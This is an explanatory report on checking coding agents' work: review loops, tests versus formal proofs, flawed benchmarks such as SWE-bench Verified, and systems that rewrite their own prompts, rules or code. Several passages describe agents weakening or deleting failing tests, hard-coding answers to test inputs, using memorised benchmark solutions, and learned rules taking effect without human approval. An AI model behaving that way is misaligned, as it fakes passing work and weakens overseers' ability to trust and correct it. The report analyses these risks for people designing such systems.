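The writer's own report was a nearly worthless stopping rule, since it declared almost every program finished after one revision. Another model's approval was much better, and tests were slightly better still. The functions were short and had good tests, and the 29.5% figure is very uncertain (15% to 45%), but the writer's report was clearly worse than the other two rules. Tests also kept the loop running when the first attempt had failed, so this rule produced more correct programs as well as fewer wrong ones.

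Handing the change to a person is usually a fallback for the other rules. The workflow in *Autonomous PR Review Loop* ends when the reviewing bots find nothing that needs action, and passes the PR to a person if it reaches the round limit first. One program counts the rounds and alone decides whether to continue, while a separate agent makes all the edits.

A person can also decide that the whole approach is wrong, which is unlikely to happen in a loop of small repairs. *Review Loop* expects a well-defined change to take two or three rounds, and tells the agent to stop and look for the cause if must-fix findings still appear at round five. By then, somebody may have to understand five layers of repairs. For a change to payment code, it may be less work to involve a person after the second failed repair than after the fifth.

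One of its other rules is riskier. If a must-fix finding concerns code from the previous round's repair, *Review Loop* treats that repair as having gone beyond the task and tells the agent to file the problem separately. This keeps the change small, but the shop's voucher bug was such a finding, and the shop would knowingly merge it unless the writer also undid the faulty repair.

However the loop ends, the harness has to choose which version to keep, and the latest is not always the best. Gao and colleagues' model produced some correct programs and then lost them. A harness that saved every version could recover those programs without further repairs, if it could reliably identify them.

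## What tests and proofs add to a reviewer's opinion

A harness that saves every version of a program still needs a way to tell which ones are correct. A reviewer that reads the code predicts what it will do, and the prediction depends on the reviewer's assumptions about everything the code interacts with. Running the program lets the reviewer observe what it does instead of predicting it.

Suppose the online shop's payment provider reads the idempotency key from the request's header, but the coding agent puts it in the body. Reviewing models that make the same mistake will approve the code. A test that sends the same request twice to the provider's practice system will still expose the mistake, because it will produce two charges. But the test will miss the mistake if the agent runs it against a fake provider that it wrote itself, because the fake will also look for the key in the body.

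A test covers only the inputs it runs, and it needs a source of correct answers, called an oracle. Checks differ mostly in how many inputs they cover and where the correct answers come from.

### Six checks on one function

The shop's payment function calculates an order's price in cents, computes a key and sends the request, then retries if no reply arrives. Each check in the table would catch one fault in this function and miss another.

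| Check | What a pass establishes | A fault it catches | A fault it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Every value is of the declared kind | The price arrives as the text "19.99" | A €20 voucher costs 20 cents, because both amounts are whole numbers |
| Unit test | The function works in the chosen cases | A lost reply leads to a second charge | A server restart leads to a second charge |
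| End-to-end test | A customer can complete one route through the shop | The checkout page never passes on the order number | Two identical vouchers lead to one charge |
| Property test | No generated input breaks a general rule | Two identical vouchers lead to one charge | A retry comes after the provider has deleted the key |
| Differential test | The old and new versions agree on the inputs compared | The new version rounds discounts differently | Both versions calculate the tax wrongly |
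| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input, under stated assumptions | The key changes after a restart | The function charges the wrong amount, which the property doesn't mention |

A type check compares the kind of value each part of the code expects with the kind other parts supply, without running the program. It covers every path through the code, even those no test reaches, but establishes little about any of them. The shop could get more from it by declaring euros and cents as separate types, so that the checker rejects code that mixes them.

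A unit test calls one function on its own, usually with stand-ins for the database and any outside services. It runs quickly, so an agent can repeat it after every edit. An end-to-end test of an online shop uses the whole running site as a customer would, from adding a voucher to the cart to reaching the confirmation page. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests for anyone who must focus on one kind, because they are hard to fool and show what broke. In its example, a unit test reports only a 30-second timeout, while an end-to-end test shows that the payment form never loaded and the "Place order" button stayed disabled. But end-to-end tests are slower and more often flaky, and each follows a single route, so a test that buys one voucher doesn't check whether a customer can buy two.

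For a property test, the developer states a rule, and a library generates thousands of inputs that might break it. The shop's rule could be that the number of charges equals the number of purchases. The chance of finding a bug depends heavily on how the library picks its inputs. If each test makes two purchases by one customer, at prices drawn from 10,000 equally likely values, the prices match on average once in 10,000 tests. A thousand tests would miss the voucher bug about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). With only five possible prices, they would almost certainly find it.

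Osmani argues that property tests keep agents honest because the edge cases don't come from the agent that wrote the code. The inputs are independent of that agent, but the rule being tested often isn't. If the agent assumes that two payments of the same amount must be a repeat, it could write that assumption as the rule, and code with the voucher bug would then pass thousands of test cases.

A differential test gives the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and reports any difference. Osmani recommends random inputs or a sample of real traffic, along with a list of approved differences. No one has to write down the right answers, so it is a good check for moving a program to another language. This may help explain Ronacher's success with loops for that kind of work. The test is less useful for a repair. The old payment function charges twice after a lost reply, so the test would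 flag the corrected function in exactly the cases the shop wanted to change.

### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof shows that a property follows by fixed rules of logic from the program and some stated assumptions. In languages such as Dafny and Lean, a checking program verifies every step, so once it accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the author, whether that is an unreliable model or a logician. With a model's review comments, readers have to either trust the model or check the comments some other way.

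Take the property that no purchase leads to more than one charge. Let $h$ be any history of purchases, lost replies, timeouts and restarts, let $A(h)$ mean that the assumptions hold in that history, and let $c(p,h)$ be the number of charges for purchase $p$. The proof establishes

$$\forall h:\ A(h) \Rightarrow \forall p \in h:\ c(p,h) \le 1$$

The proof's main assumption is that the provider charges at most once for each key. The proof must then show that all requests for one purchase carry the same key. This is true at the start, when the function has sent nothing. The proof then takes each kind of event that can come next and shows that it cannot make the statement false. By induction, the statement holds for histories of any length, which no number of tests could establish. If the function keeps the key only in memory, the step for a restart fails and the checker rejects the proof.

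However, if the function computes the key from the customer's number and the amount, the checker accepts the proof despite the voucher bug. When a customer makes two identical purchases, the shop charges for only one and gives away a voucher. The code still meets its specification, which requires at most one charge per purchase.

The shop could instead require exactly one charge for every purchase that the function reports as paid. The checker would then reject the voucher bug, but it would accept a function that charges one cent for everything, unless the specification also states the amount. It would also accept a function that reports every payment as failed. To rule that out, the specification has to require that payments eventually succeed, which nobody can prove without assuming that the provider eventually replies. If the specification treats each order as one purchase, it also doesn't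 cover a subscription's February payment.

Somebody has to think of each of these requirements, just as they would a test. One way to find missing requirements is to write a deliberately useless program and see whether it meets the specification.

Models have become very good at writing proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. That theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but specifying a correct payment for a shop takes many more lines, and some of the rules may be known only to someone in the accounts department. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. If a model also writes the specification, a person should at least read it.

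### Tests that the agent writes or changes

Coding agents often write both the code and its tests. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into both. In odds form, the evidence from a passing test is

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

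If 80% of an agent's programs are right, the odds that any one of them is right are 4 to 1. Independent tests that pass every right program and a tenth of the wrong ones raise the odds for a program that passes to 40 to 1, or 97.6%. But if half of the wrong programs come from a misunderstanding that the agent also wrote into the tests, those programs all pass. The tests then pass 55% of wrong programs, and the odds rise only to about 7 to 1, or 88%. These rates are invented, and the *Reflexion* results suggest that the real ones vary widely between sets of problems.

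Anthropic advises customers to have the agent write a test that reproduces the bug, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, and commit it before changing the code. Anthropic calls a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, "proof the bug is gone". That claim is too strong, because the shop's lost-reply test could meet both conditions and pass while a server restart still caused a double charge.

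A related check is to run the agent's new tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use this check in *Introducing FrontierCode* to grade the tests that agents write. A test that passes on the faulty code does not detect the fault. But a test that fails doesn't necessarily detect it either. If the test calls a function introduced by the fix, it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's advice to look at the reason for the failure is therefore important.

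An agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening or deleting it. A line in CLAUDE.md can tell the agent to fix the code and leave the test alone, but the agent may not follow it. A hook, a small program that the harness runs at set moments, can block the edit, but some edits are legitimate. If the shop decides to allow three retries instead of one, somebody has to change the old test. Blocking edits also doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Property tests make that harder because their inputs change from run to run.

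Flaky tests are a problem even when nobody tampers with them. Osmani warns that they train an agent to rerun the tests when it should fix the code.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the project's developers fixed it. Its change has to pass hidden tests taken from the original fix, along with older tests that check whether existing features still work. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after expert engineers had screened the problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

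OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

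The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. One problem's tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. A test that rejects most correct solutions therefore favours models that have memorised the original solution.

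OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the hard problems it chose to audit. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, though the others may have flaws too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It probably passes some of these from memory.

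OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the benchmark's tests were also too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%.

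Experts built and checked these benchmarks, and an ordinary company's tests may well be worse. If an agent in a review loop must keep working until every test passes, a test that wrongly rejects correct code will make the agent keep changing that code.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even good tests leave out much of what a reviewer looks for. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes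 that passed the tests.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though it passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure doesn't describe current agents. Still, the result is evidence against treating a test score as the share of usable changes.

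Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a change is fit to merge. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for their own projects. Tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. To check the criteria, each maintainer tried to get a wrong solution past them, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria rejected it.

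A language model can avoid the `get_annotation` problem by adapting the tests to the names and wording the agent used. This lets more correct solutions pass, but the model could also remove the part of a test that would have caught a fault.

One task was to write a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so no test of the program's current output could reveal the problem. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of that warning will move. A reader can see this in the code, and the maintainer treated it as a reason to refuse the change.

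Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks, has more such requirements, and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. An agent that repairs the shop's payment function but leaves the same retry fault in the refund function would score lower. The reference solutions also needed work, and in 80% of the tasks they differ from the change that the project had merged. One automated audit found a security hole in a project's own code.

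*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The comparison isn't quite equal because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task.

The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails any blocking requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all still loses points for lesser faults, so the share that met every blocking requirement is at least 49.1% and probably higher. Maintainers wrote the requirements in advance but did not read each solution. A stricter or more lenient group would have produced different scores for the same code.

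### Another check or another attempt

A separate grader can improve results without running anything. Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests of structured file generation, Claude's success rate was up to 10 percentage points higher when a separate grader checked its work against a list of criteria than in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The files were probably office documents, because Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports gains of 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement in code. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* also credits a gain of up to 10 points in such tests to the product as a whole, and describes Claude as evaluating itself, so it is unclear how much separating the grader contributed.

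A grader that sends work back also gives the agent more attempts. To find out whether the checking helps, an experiment has to compare it with using the same amount of computing on attempts without checking. Kadam made this comparison for techniques meant to make code more secure, efficient or maintainable. In a review of 628 studies, he found that few had matched the computing budgets and only 70 had measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

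Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models with equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs independently and a ranking program keeps one. The ranking relied heavily on a static analyser, which counts suspicious patterns without running the code. On measures that the ranking didn't use, best-of-n matched or beat each of five techniques, including self-refinement and a reviewer agent, in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. Much of the improvement that people credit to a reviewer agent may therefore come from the extra calls.

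Sending the analyser's warnings back to the model that wrote the code beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings. A judging model rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. On HumanEval+, this loop cut the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt, even though it used some tests to guard against breakages. That loss may be specific to HumanEval+, an old benchmark that models have probably seen in training. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by a statistically significant amount.

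In a larger comparison on the open model Gemma 4 31B, 51 of 66 published techniques appeared to do better on their main aim than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n at equal cost, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. If all 66 had been exactly as good as best-of-n, chance would have produced one or two apparent winners at the usual 95% level. The techniques might do better on a stronger model. The study was about the quality of generated code, so it doesn't show that a reviewer is useless for finding bugs in a large repository.

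On both Gemma models, the programs that best-of-n selected became less likely to pass hidden tests as the number of attempts grew. With more candidates, the ranking was more likely to pick one that satisfied the analyser but didn't work.

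## How a system rewrites its own instructions

Picking the best of several programs doesn't improve the agent's work on the next task, because the agent starts that task with the same model and prompt. An agent that failed to make the shop's payment code safe to retry may repeat the mistake in the refund code. Preventing this requires changing what the agent reads or how its harness works, and in many systems a model now proposes the change.

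The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the program from changes to the agent. The quality of one is weak evidence of the quality of the other. An agent may overgeneralise from a successful repair or get a useful diagnosis from a failed one. Only its performance on later tasks can show whether it has improved.

### The revision algorithm

Most of these systems follow some version of six steps:

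1. The harness collects failures, such as failed tests, rejected findings or production incidents, along with a record of what the agent did.
2. A model reads the record and diagnoses the cause.
3. The model proposes an edit to a prompt, an instruction file, a stored memory or the agent's own code.
4. The harness runs the edited version on test tasks.
5. An acceptance gate keeps the edit or discards it.
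6. The harness stores the accepted version, and later tasks start from it.

Zhou and colleagues write the proposal and the gate as

$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's configuration after $t$ rounds, $\tau_t$ is the record of its actions and observations, $f_t$ is the feedback on the results, and $U$ is whatever turns these into a proposed configuration. Self-Refine's 2023 equation had no such gate, so each new draft replaced the last.

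Many products skip the fourth step and start using an edit without testing it. Hurrying lets the agent benefit from the edit sooner, but an early edit may be based on a single failure when waiting could provide several to learn from.

### One rule and its exceptions

Suppose the shop's agent stores each order's status as text. In one place it writes "canceled", but the shipping code looks for "cancelled", so the shop ships an order the customer had called off. A model reads the incident report and concludes that nothing stopped the program from using a misspelt status.

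In *Reviewer-gates*, the developer Alexis Hernandez (2026) tells his reviewing agent to flag any text field whose possible values are fixed and known. The writer should instead use an enum, a type that lists the permitted values. Under this rule, the shop's agent makes the order status an enum. When it later misspells a status while adding refunds, the compiler rejects the program before anyone runs it.

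The same advice does harm without its condition. Suppose the model shortens the rule to "Status fields must be enums". The payment provider's messages also contain a status, but the provider controls the possible values and can add new ones. An agent that follows the shortened rule will write an enum of today's values. When the provider adds "under review", the shop's program can't read the message and fails to record a payment. Hernandez's version avoids this because it applies only to fixed sets of values, and it also names exceptions such as free text and identifiers.

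A gate that replays the original incident accepts both versions because both prevent the misspelling. To tell them apart, it needs a negative case, meaning a change where the reviewer should *not* apply the rule. Somebody has to think of that case without help from the incident report.

### What the model edits

A system can edit different parts of itself, from its notes to its harness. Deeper changes, such as those to the harness, usually affect more decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

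The shallowest edits are to instruction files and memory. In Claude Code, developers write CLAUDE.md, while Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on the developers' corrections and preferences. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude proposes each auto memory note and decides whether to keep it. A reviewer's rules are similar text, but they affect every later change the reviewer reads.

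Prompt optimisers edit whole prompts and test the result. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs it on a few example tasks. A model reads the full record of the run, including any error messages, identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA discards the new prompt unless it scores higher than the old one on the same examples. If it does, GEPA measures it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

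GEPA sometimes builds on a prompt that doesn't have the best average score. It finds the best prompt for each task in the larger set, then picks among these winners in proportion to how many tasks each one wins. Suppose that, on 20 tasks for the shop's reviewer, one prompt does best on 15 payment bugs and another on five security flaws. GEPA will build on the first about three-quarters of the time and the second about a quarter, so a lesson that helps with only a few tasks isn't lost early. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average. People choose the tasks and the scoring but don't approve each prompt.

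The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. For a coding agent, such a proof would need a definition of "help" that covers all its future tasks. Zhang's team used benchmark tests instead of a proof.

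One system starts with a simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it selects a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and suggests a general improvement, such as a tool for viewing part of a file. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The underlying model stays the same.

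A new version enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a weak agent can have strong descendants. This test suits a search in which nobody uses the intermediate versions, but a company that deployed every accepted version immediately would need a stricter one.

### A rule or an enforced check

In production, the simplest revision responds to a recurring failure. Osmani describes an agent that repeatedly fails a test that checks the logs for user data. The developer can add an explicit rule to CLAUDE.md or create a hook, which Osmani writes "(mostly)" stops the problem.

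A hook runs even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it can only block what a program can recognise. The shop's hook could reject a log entry containing an email address, but it could easily miss a customer's name in a free-text delivery note.

Hernandez moved his rules out of CLAUDE.md because an agent can ignore the same instruction ten times in one conversation. He keeps them in separate reviewer files, each limited to certain parts of the code. For each reviewer file, a separate agent checks the change, and the agent writing the code can't finish until all the reviewers pass the change. When he notices a new fault, he adds a rule himself. A pull request now takes 30 to 120 minutes, so he skips the process for prototypes and small fixes.

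He says that once he adds a rule, the pattern "never gets through again". That is too strong, because his reviewers are language models and can miss things. The enum is closer to a guarantee, since the compiler checks it every time.

### Anthropic's incident tests

The Claude Code team sets a stricter condition for changing its reviewer, based on how the reviewer scores on past incidents. According to paddo, the condition applies to changes in prompts, tools and model. The incidents are bugs that did real damage, which makes them more relevant than planted faults.

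A test set made only of past incidents measures how many bugs the reviewer misses, but not how many false alarms it raises. A prompt that told the reviewer to report anything remotely suspicious would raise the score, so a team that copies this method also needs to include code changes that have no bugs in its test set.

The choice of test cases can also favour a new model over the old one. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, warns that tests chosen because today's model fails them may measure that model's particular weaknesses. Tests drawn from past incidents partly have this problem, because each bug got past the reviewer in use at the time. They include bugs the old model missed, but none that only the new model would miss. Martin still recommends including production failures, along with cases that a person judged hard for a reason they can state.

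Chance can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a reviewer always catches 10 of 50 incidents, never catches 20, and catches each of the other 20 half the time. If each version were run once, a change with no effect would still raise the score 44% of the time. Requiring a gain of at least five incidents would cut that to 8%, but the gate would also reject many small improvements. Running each version several times reduces the noise and rejects fewer small improvements, but it costs more.

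Anthropic now sells tools for building such gates. Its `build-eval` command has Claude assemble test cases and wait for a person to confirm them. The `hillclimb` command then has Claude improve an application one change at a time and check the result on held-out examples, which Claude doesn't use when choosing its edits.

Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried these tools on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before he had read any of the conversations, Claude listed several possible failures and asked him to choose one to test. He picked the recommended option because he expected most users to do the same. Husain thinks people should look at the data first. This seems right, because edits can pass a test for an imagined failure without fixing the real ones.

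Comparing results with and without the instructions is also useful, because a rule may do no harm and still add nothing. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* describes such a comparison for plugins, and teams can make passing CI depend on the score. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* adds agents that compare two versions of a set of instructions without being told which is which.

### Rules from human review comments

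Kleene, a review system at the Japanese property-technology company GA technologies, extracts rules from comments that human reviewers left on merged pull requests. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) tracked these rules over 65 days of use.

A model first discards duplicates and comments that are too specific or of little value. The remaining comments go through a test that Asada and colleagues call the reproduction gate. Kleene restores the code as it was when the person commented, hides the comment, and has a model review the change up to three times. If the model makes the same point, a rule would add little, so Kleene discards the comment. This happened in about a third of 974 recorded tests.

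For the rest, a model drafts a rule, and Kleene checks whether the reviewer applies it to the original change and to an invented example. The model makes the rule more specific if the reviewer fails to comment on the original change, and more general if it fails to comment on the invented example. Neither check includes code that the reviewer should not comment on, so an overly broad rule like "Status fields must be enums" could pass both.

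Kleene's developers had deployed 544 rules by the end of the study. The reviewer had at least one opportunity to use 464 of them:

| What happened to the rule | Rules | Share of 464 |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer cited it in at least one draft comment | 259 | 56% |
| Kleene kept at least one of those comments for the developer | 195 | 42% |
| At least one such comment led to a recorded code change | 94 | 20% |

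The reviewer never cited 205 of the rules, more than dropped out at any other stage. Kleene doesn't record which rules the reviewer opened, so some of these may have been irrelevant to the changes, and the reviewer may have overlooked others. A rule's length, number of triggers and similar properties barely predicted whether it would be useful. Keeping the half that ranked highest on these properties would have retained 54% of the rules that later produced a comment for a developer, compared with 49% for a random half.

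A review comment that cites a rule doesn't prove that the rule helped, either. Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that cited 12 of the rules, and 45 of the comments requested no change. In 27 of those 45, the reviewer judged that the rule applied but that the code already met its aim or the change could wait.

The rules also contained much that the human reviewers had never written. In one pull request, a person suggested a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The model turned this into a rule and added that, without an upper limit, loops and external calls grow with the number of items. Two months later, the automated reviewer cited that addition when it objected to an error notification inside a loop. Later comments relied on 56 separate clauses in the 12 rules, and only two of these were explicit in the original discussion. In 38, the model had extended the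 human's point, and the other 16 had no counterpart in the discussion. The model's additions may still be good ones.

Asada and colleagues also compared the extracted rules with the unedited human comments on 20 constructed changes. Ten of these required a finding. The reviewer gave a complete finding for three of the ten with no added knowledge, eight with the comments and all ten with the rules. In five other changes, an exception written into the rule applied, so the reviewer should not have asked for the change. It wrongly asked for the change once with no added knowledge, four times with the comments and twice with the rules. The sample is too small to show that extraction helps, but the results suggest that written exceptions matter and that a reviewer sometimes ignores them.

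### Rules and memories in commercial products

Bugbot, a code reviewer made by the coding-tool company Cursor, learns rules from reactions to its comments, replies to them, and problems that human reviewers raised and it missed. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules, activates a candidate once enough evidence has built up, and can disable it if the response turns consistently negative. No person has to approve either step. By the time of publication, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning, but they had produced only about 44,000 rules, so most repositories had none.

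Until then, Cursor had relied on offline tests. It released a change to Bugbot only if the change raised the resolution rate, the share of reported problems that developers had fixed by the time of the merge. Both checks depend on what developers do with findings, which isn't the same as whether the findings are right, so a rule that suppresses true but inconvenient findings could pass either one.

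Developers can also teach Bugbot directly by starting a comment on any PR with "@cursor remember", which saves a fact as a learned rule for later reviews, according to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation. These rules live in Cursor's dashboard, outside the repository, where they can contradict the team's own rules. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer asked for each learned rule to arrive as a pull request that a person could approve. Without that step, learned rules could change without approval even if a company required a code owner to approve every edit to its written review rules.

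GitHub's Copilot stores facts about a repository, such as its conventions or which files must change together. GitHub (2026) released this memory feature as a preview in January and switched it on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers in March. Copilot's code reviewer can also use the facts that its coding agent stores. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory* documentation, Copilot checks the citations against the current branch before using the fact. Facts expire after 28 days. Repository owners can delete them sooner, but Copilot doesn't need their approval to store them.

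GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) says that this check prevents Copilot from ever using "stale or inaccurate context". The check is a good defence against facts that code changes have made outdated, but an accurate fact can still be misleading. For example, Copilot might store the fact that the shop derives its payment keys from order numbers, citing the payment function. When an agent starts on the subscription code, the fact passes the check because the cited function is unchanged. If the agent then copies the method, it will block February's payment.

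According to its *Code Review* documentation, Anthropic collects customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after a PR merges and uses them to tune the reviewer. The ratings do not change the customer's PR. If a PR makes a statement in CLAUDE.md outdated, the reviewer flags the statement, and the customer decides whether to update it.

The systems leave different decisions to people:

| System | Who proposes the edit | What decides whether to keep it | What a person does |
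|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in CLAUDE.md | A developer or Claude | The developer's judgement | Approves the rule before use |
| Claude's auto memory | Claude | Claude's judgement | Can correct the notes later |
| Anthropic's reviewer | The Claude Code team | The score on past incidents | Chooses what to try |
| `hillclimb` | Claude | The test score, with held-out examples | Approves the test cases first |
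| Kleene | A model | Checks that a model carries out | Starts the extraction |
| Bugbot's learned rules | Bugbot | Developers' responses to findings | Can edit or delete rules later |
| Copilot Memory | Copilot | Copilot's judgement, with a citation check before use | Can delete facts later |
| GEPA | A model | The score on example tasks | Chooses the tasks and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent and a diagnosing model | Whether the new agent can still edit code | Sets up the experiment |

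Edits to Claude's notes, Bugbot's rules and Copilot's memories can take effect before anyone has read them. A person can remove a bad edit, but only after noticing it.

### Small entries or whole rewrites

A model can revise instructions by rewriting the whole text or by adding and changing separate entries. The *Agentic Context Engineering* paper (2025) reported a failure of the first method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, where a model repeatedly rewrote its accumulated notes. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes.

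The paper's remedy was to store each lesson as a separate entry, with counts of how often it had helped or harmed. A model writes new entries, but ordinary code merges them into the list, so adding one lesson can't erase the others. Copilot's facts, Bugbot's rules and Kleene's rule files also keep lessons separate.

This avoids sudden losses, but the entries pile up. Kleene's developers deleted only one rule during the 65 days, although the reviewer never cited 205 of the rules. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes at the start of a session. Bugbot accepts at most 100,000 characters of rules per review and may omit the rest. Length can be a problem even below such limits. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the most important rules. Entries can also depend on each other. If the shop has one rule that requires enums and another that exempts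 the provider's messages, a reviewer that loads only the first will wrongly recommend enums for those messages.

GEPA rewrites whole prompts, but it tests each new prompt and keeps earlier ones in its pool. The same precautions would probably have saved the AppWorld notes, because a test would have shown that the short version scored almost ten points lower. Whole rewrites let a model merge duplicates and resolve contradictions, and they are reasonable when the system tests the result and can restore an earlier version. Separate entries are safer when nobody runs such a test. They are also easier for a person to approve, because a one-line addition takes seconds to read, while a missing exception is easy to overlook in a rewritten file.

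## Whether rewritten instructions make agents more reliable

An edit to an agent's instructions can fix one problem and cause others. The shop's rule about enums may prevent misspelt order statuses, and perhaps similar errors such as a misspelt currency. But if the agent applies the rule too widely, it may do worse on its next hundred tasks than it would have without the rule.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, measured these effects separately. Let $F$ be the tasks that the old agent failed, $e$ the failure that prompted the edit, and $F_c$ the failures in the same category as $e$. $Y(t)$ is 1 if the edited agent solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and a bar marks an average. Then

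$$\text{directedness} = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus \{e\})$$

$$\text{spread} = \bar{Y}(F_c \setminus \{e\}) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus F_c)$$

$$\text{net change} = \frac{\text{failures repaired} - \text{successes broken}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

Directedness is positive if edits repair the failure that prompted them more often than they repair other failures. Spread is positive if the edits also help with similar failures. An acceptance gate that compares total scores measures only the net change, not directedness or spread.

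### Edits with no visible aim

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. Before an edit, a diagnosing model reads about one of the tasks the parent agent failed, usually picked at random. If that information guides the edit, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. The public logs of six runs contain 145 edits that allow this comparison.

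Only 12 of the 145 edits (8.3%) repaired the chosen task, while the repair rate for the parent's other failures was 11.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the edits helped the chosen task more than the others. The test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points. The edits also weren't detectably more likely to repair tasks in the same programming language or repository as the chosen one.

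One reason may be that the diagnosing model is told to propose a general improvement, and the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failed task. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, a tool for changing a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. Such a tool could help with every task, and an edit that helps all failures equally has a directedness of zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the edits were useless or the diagnoses wrong.

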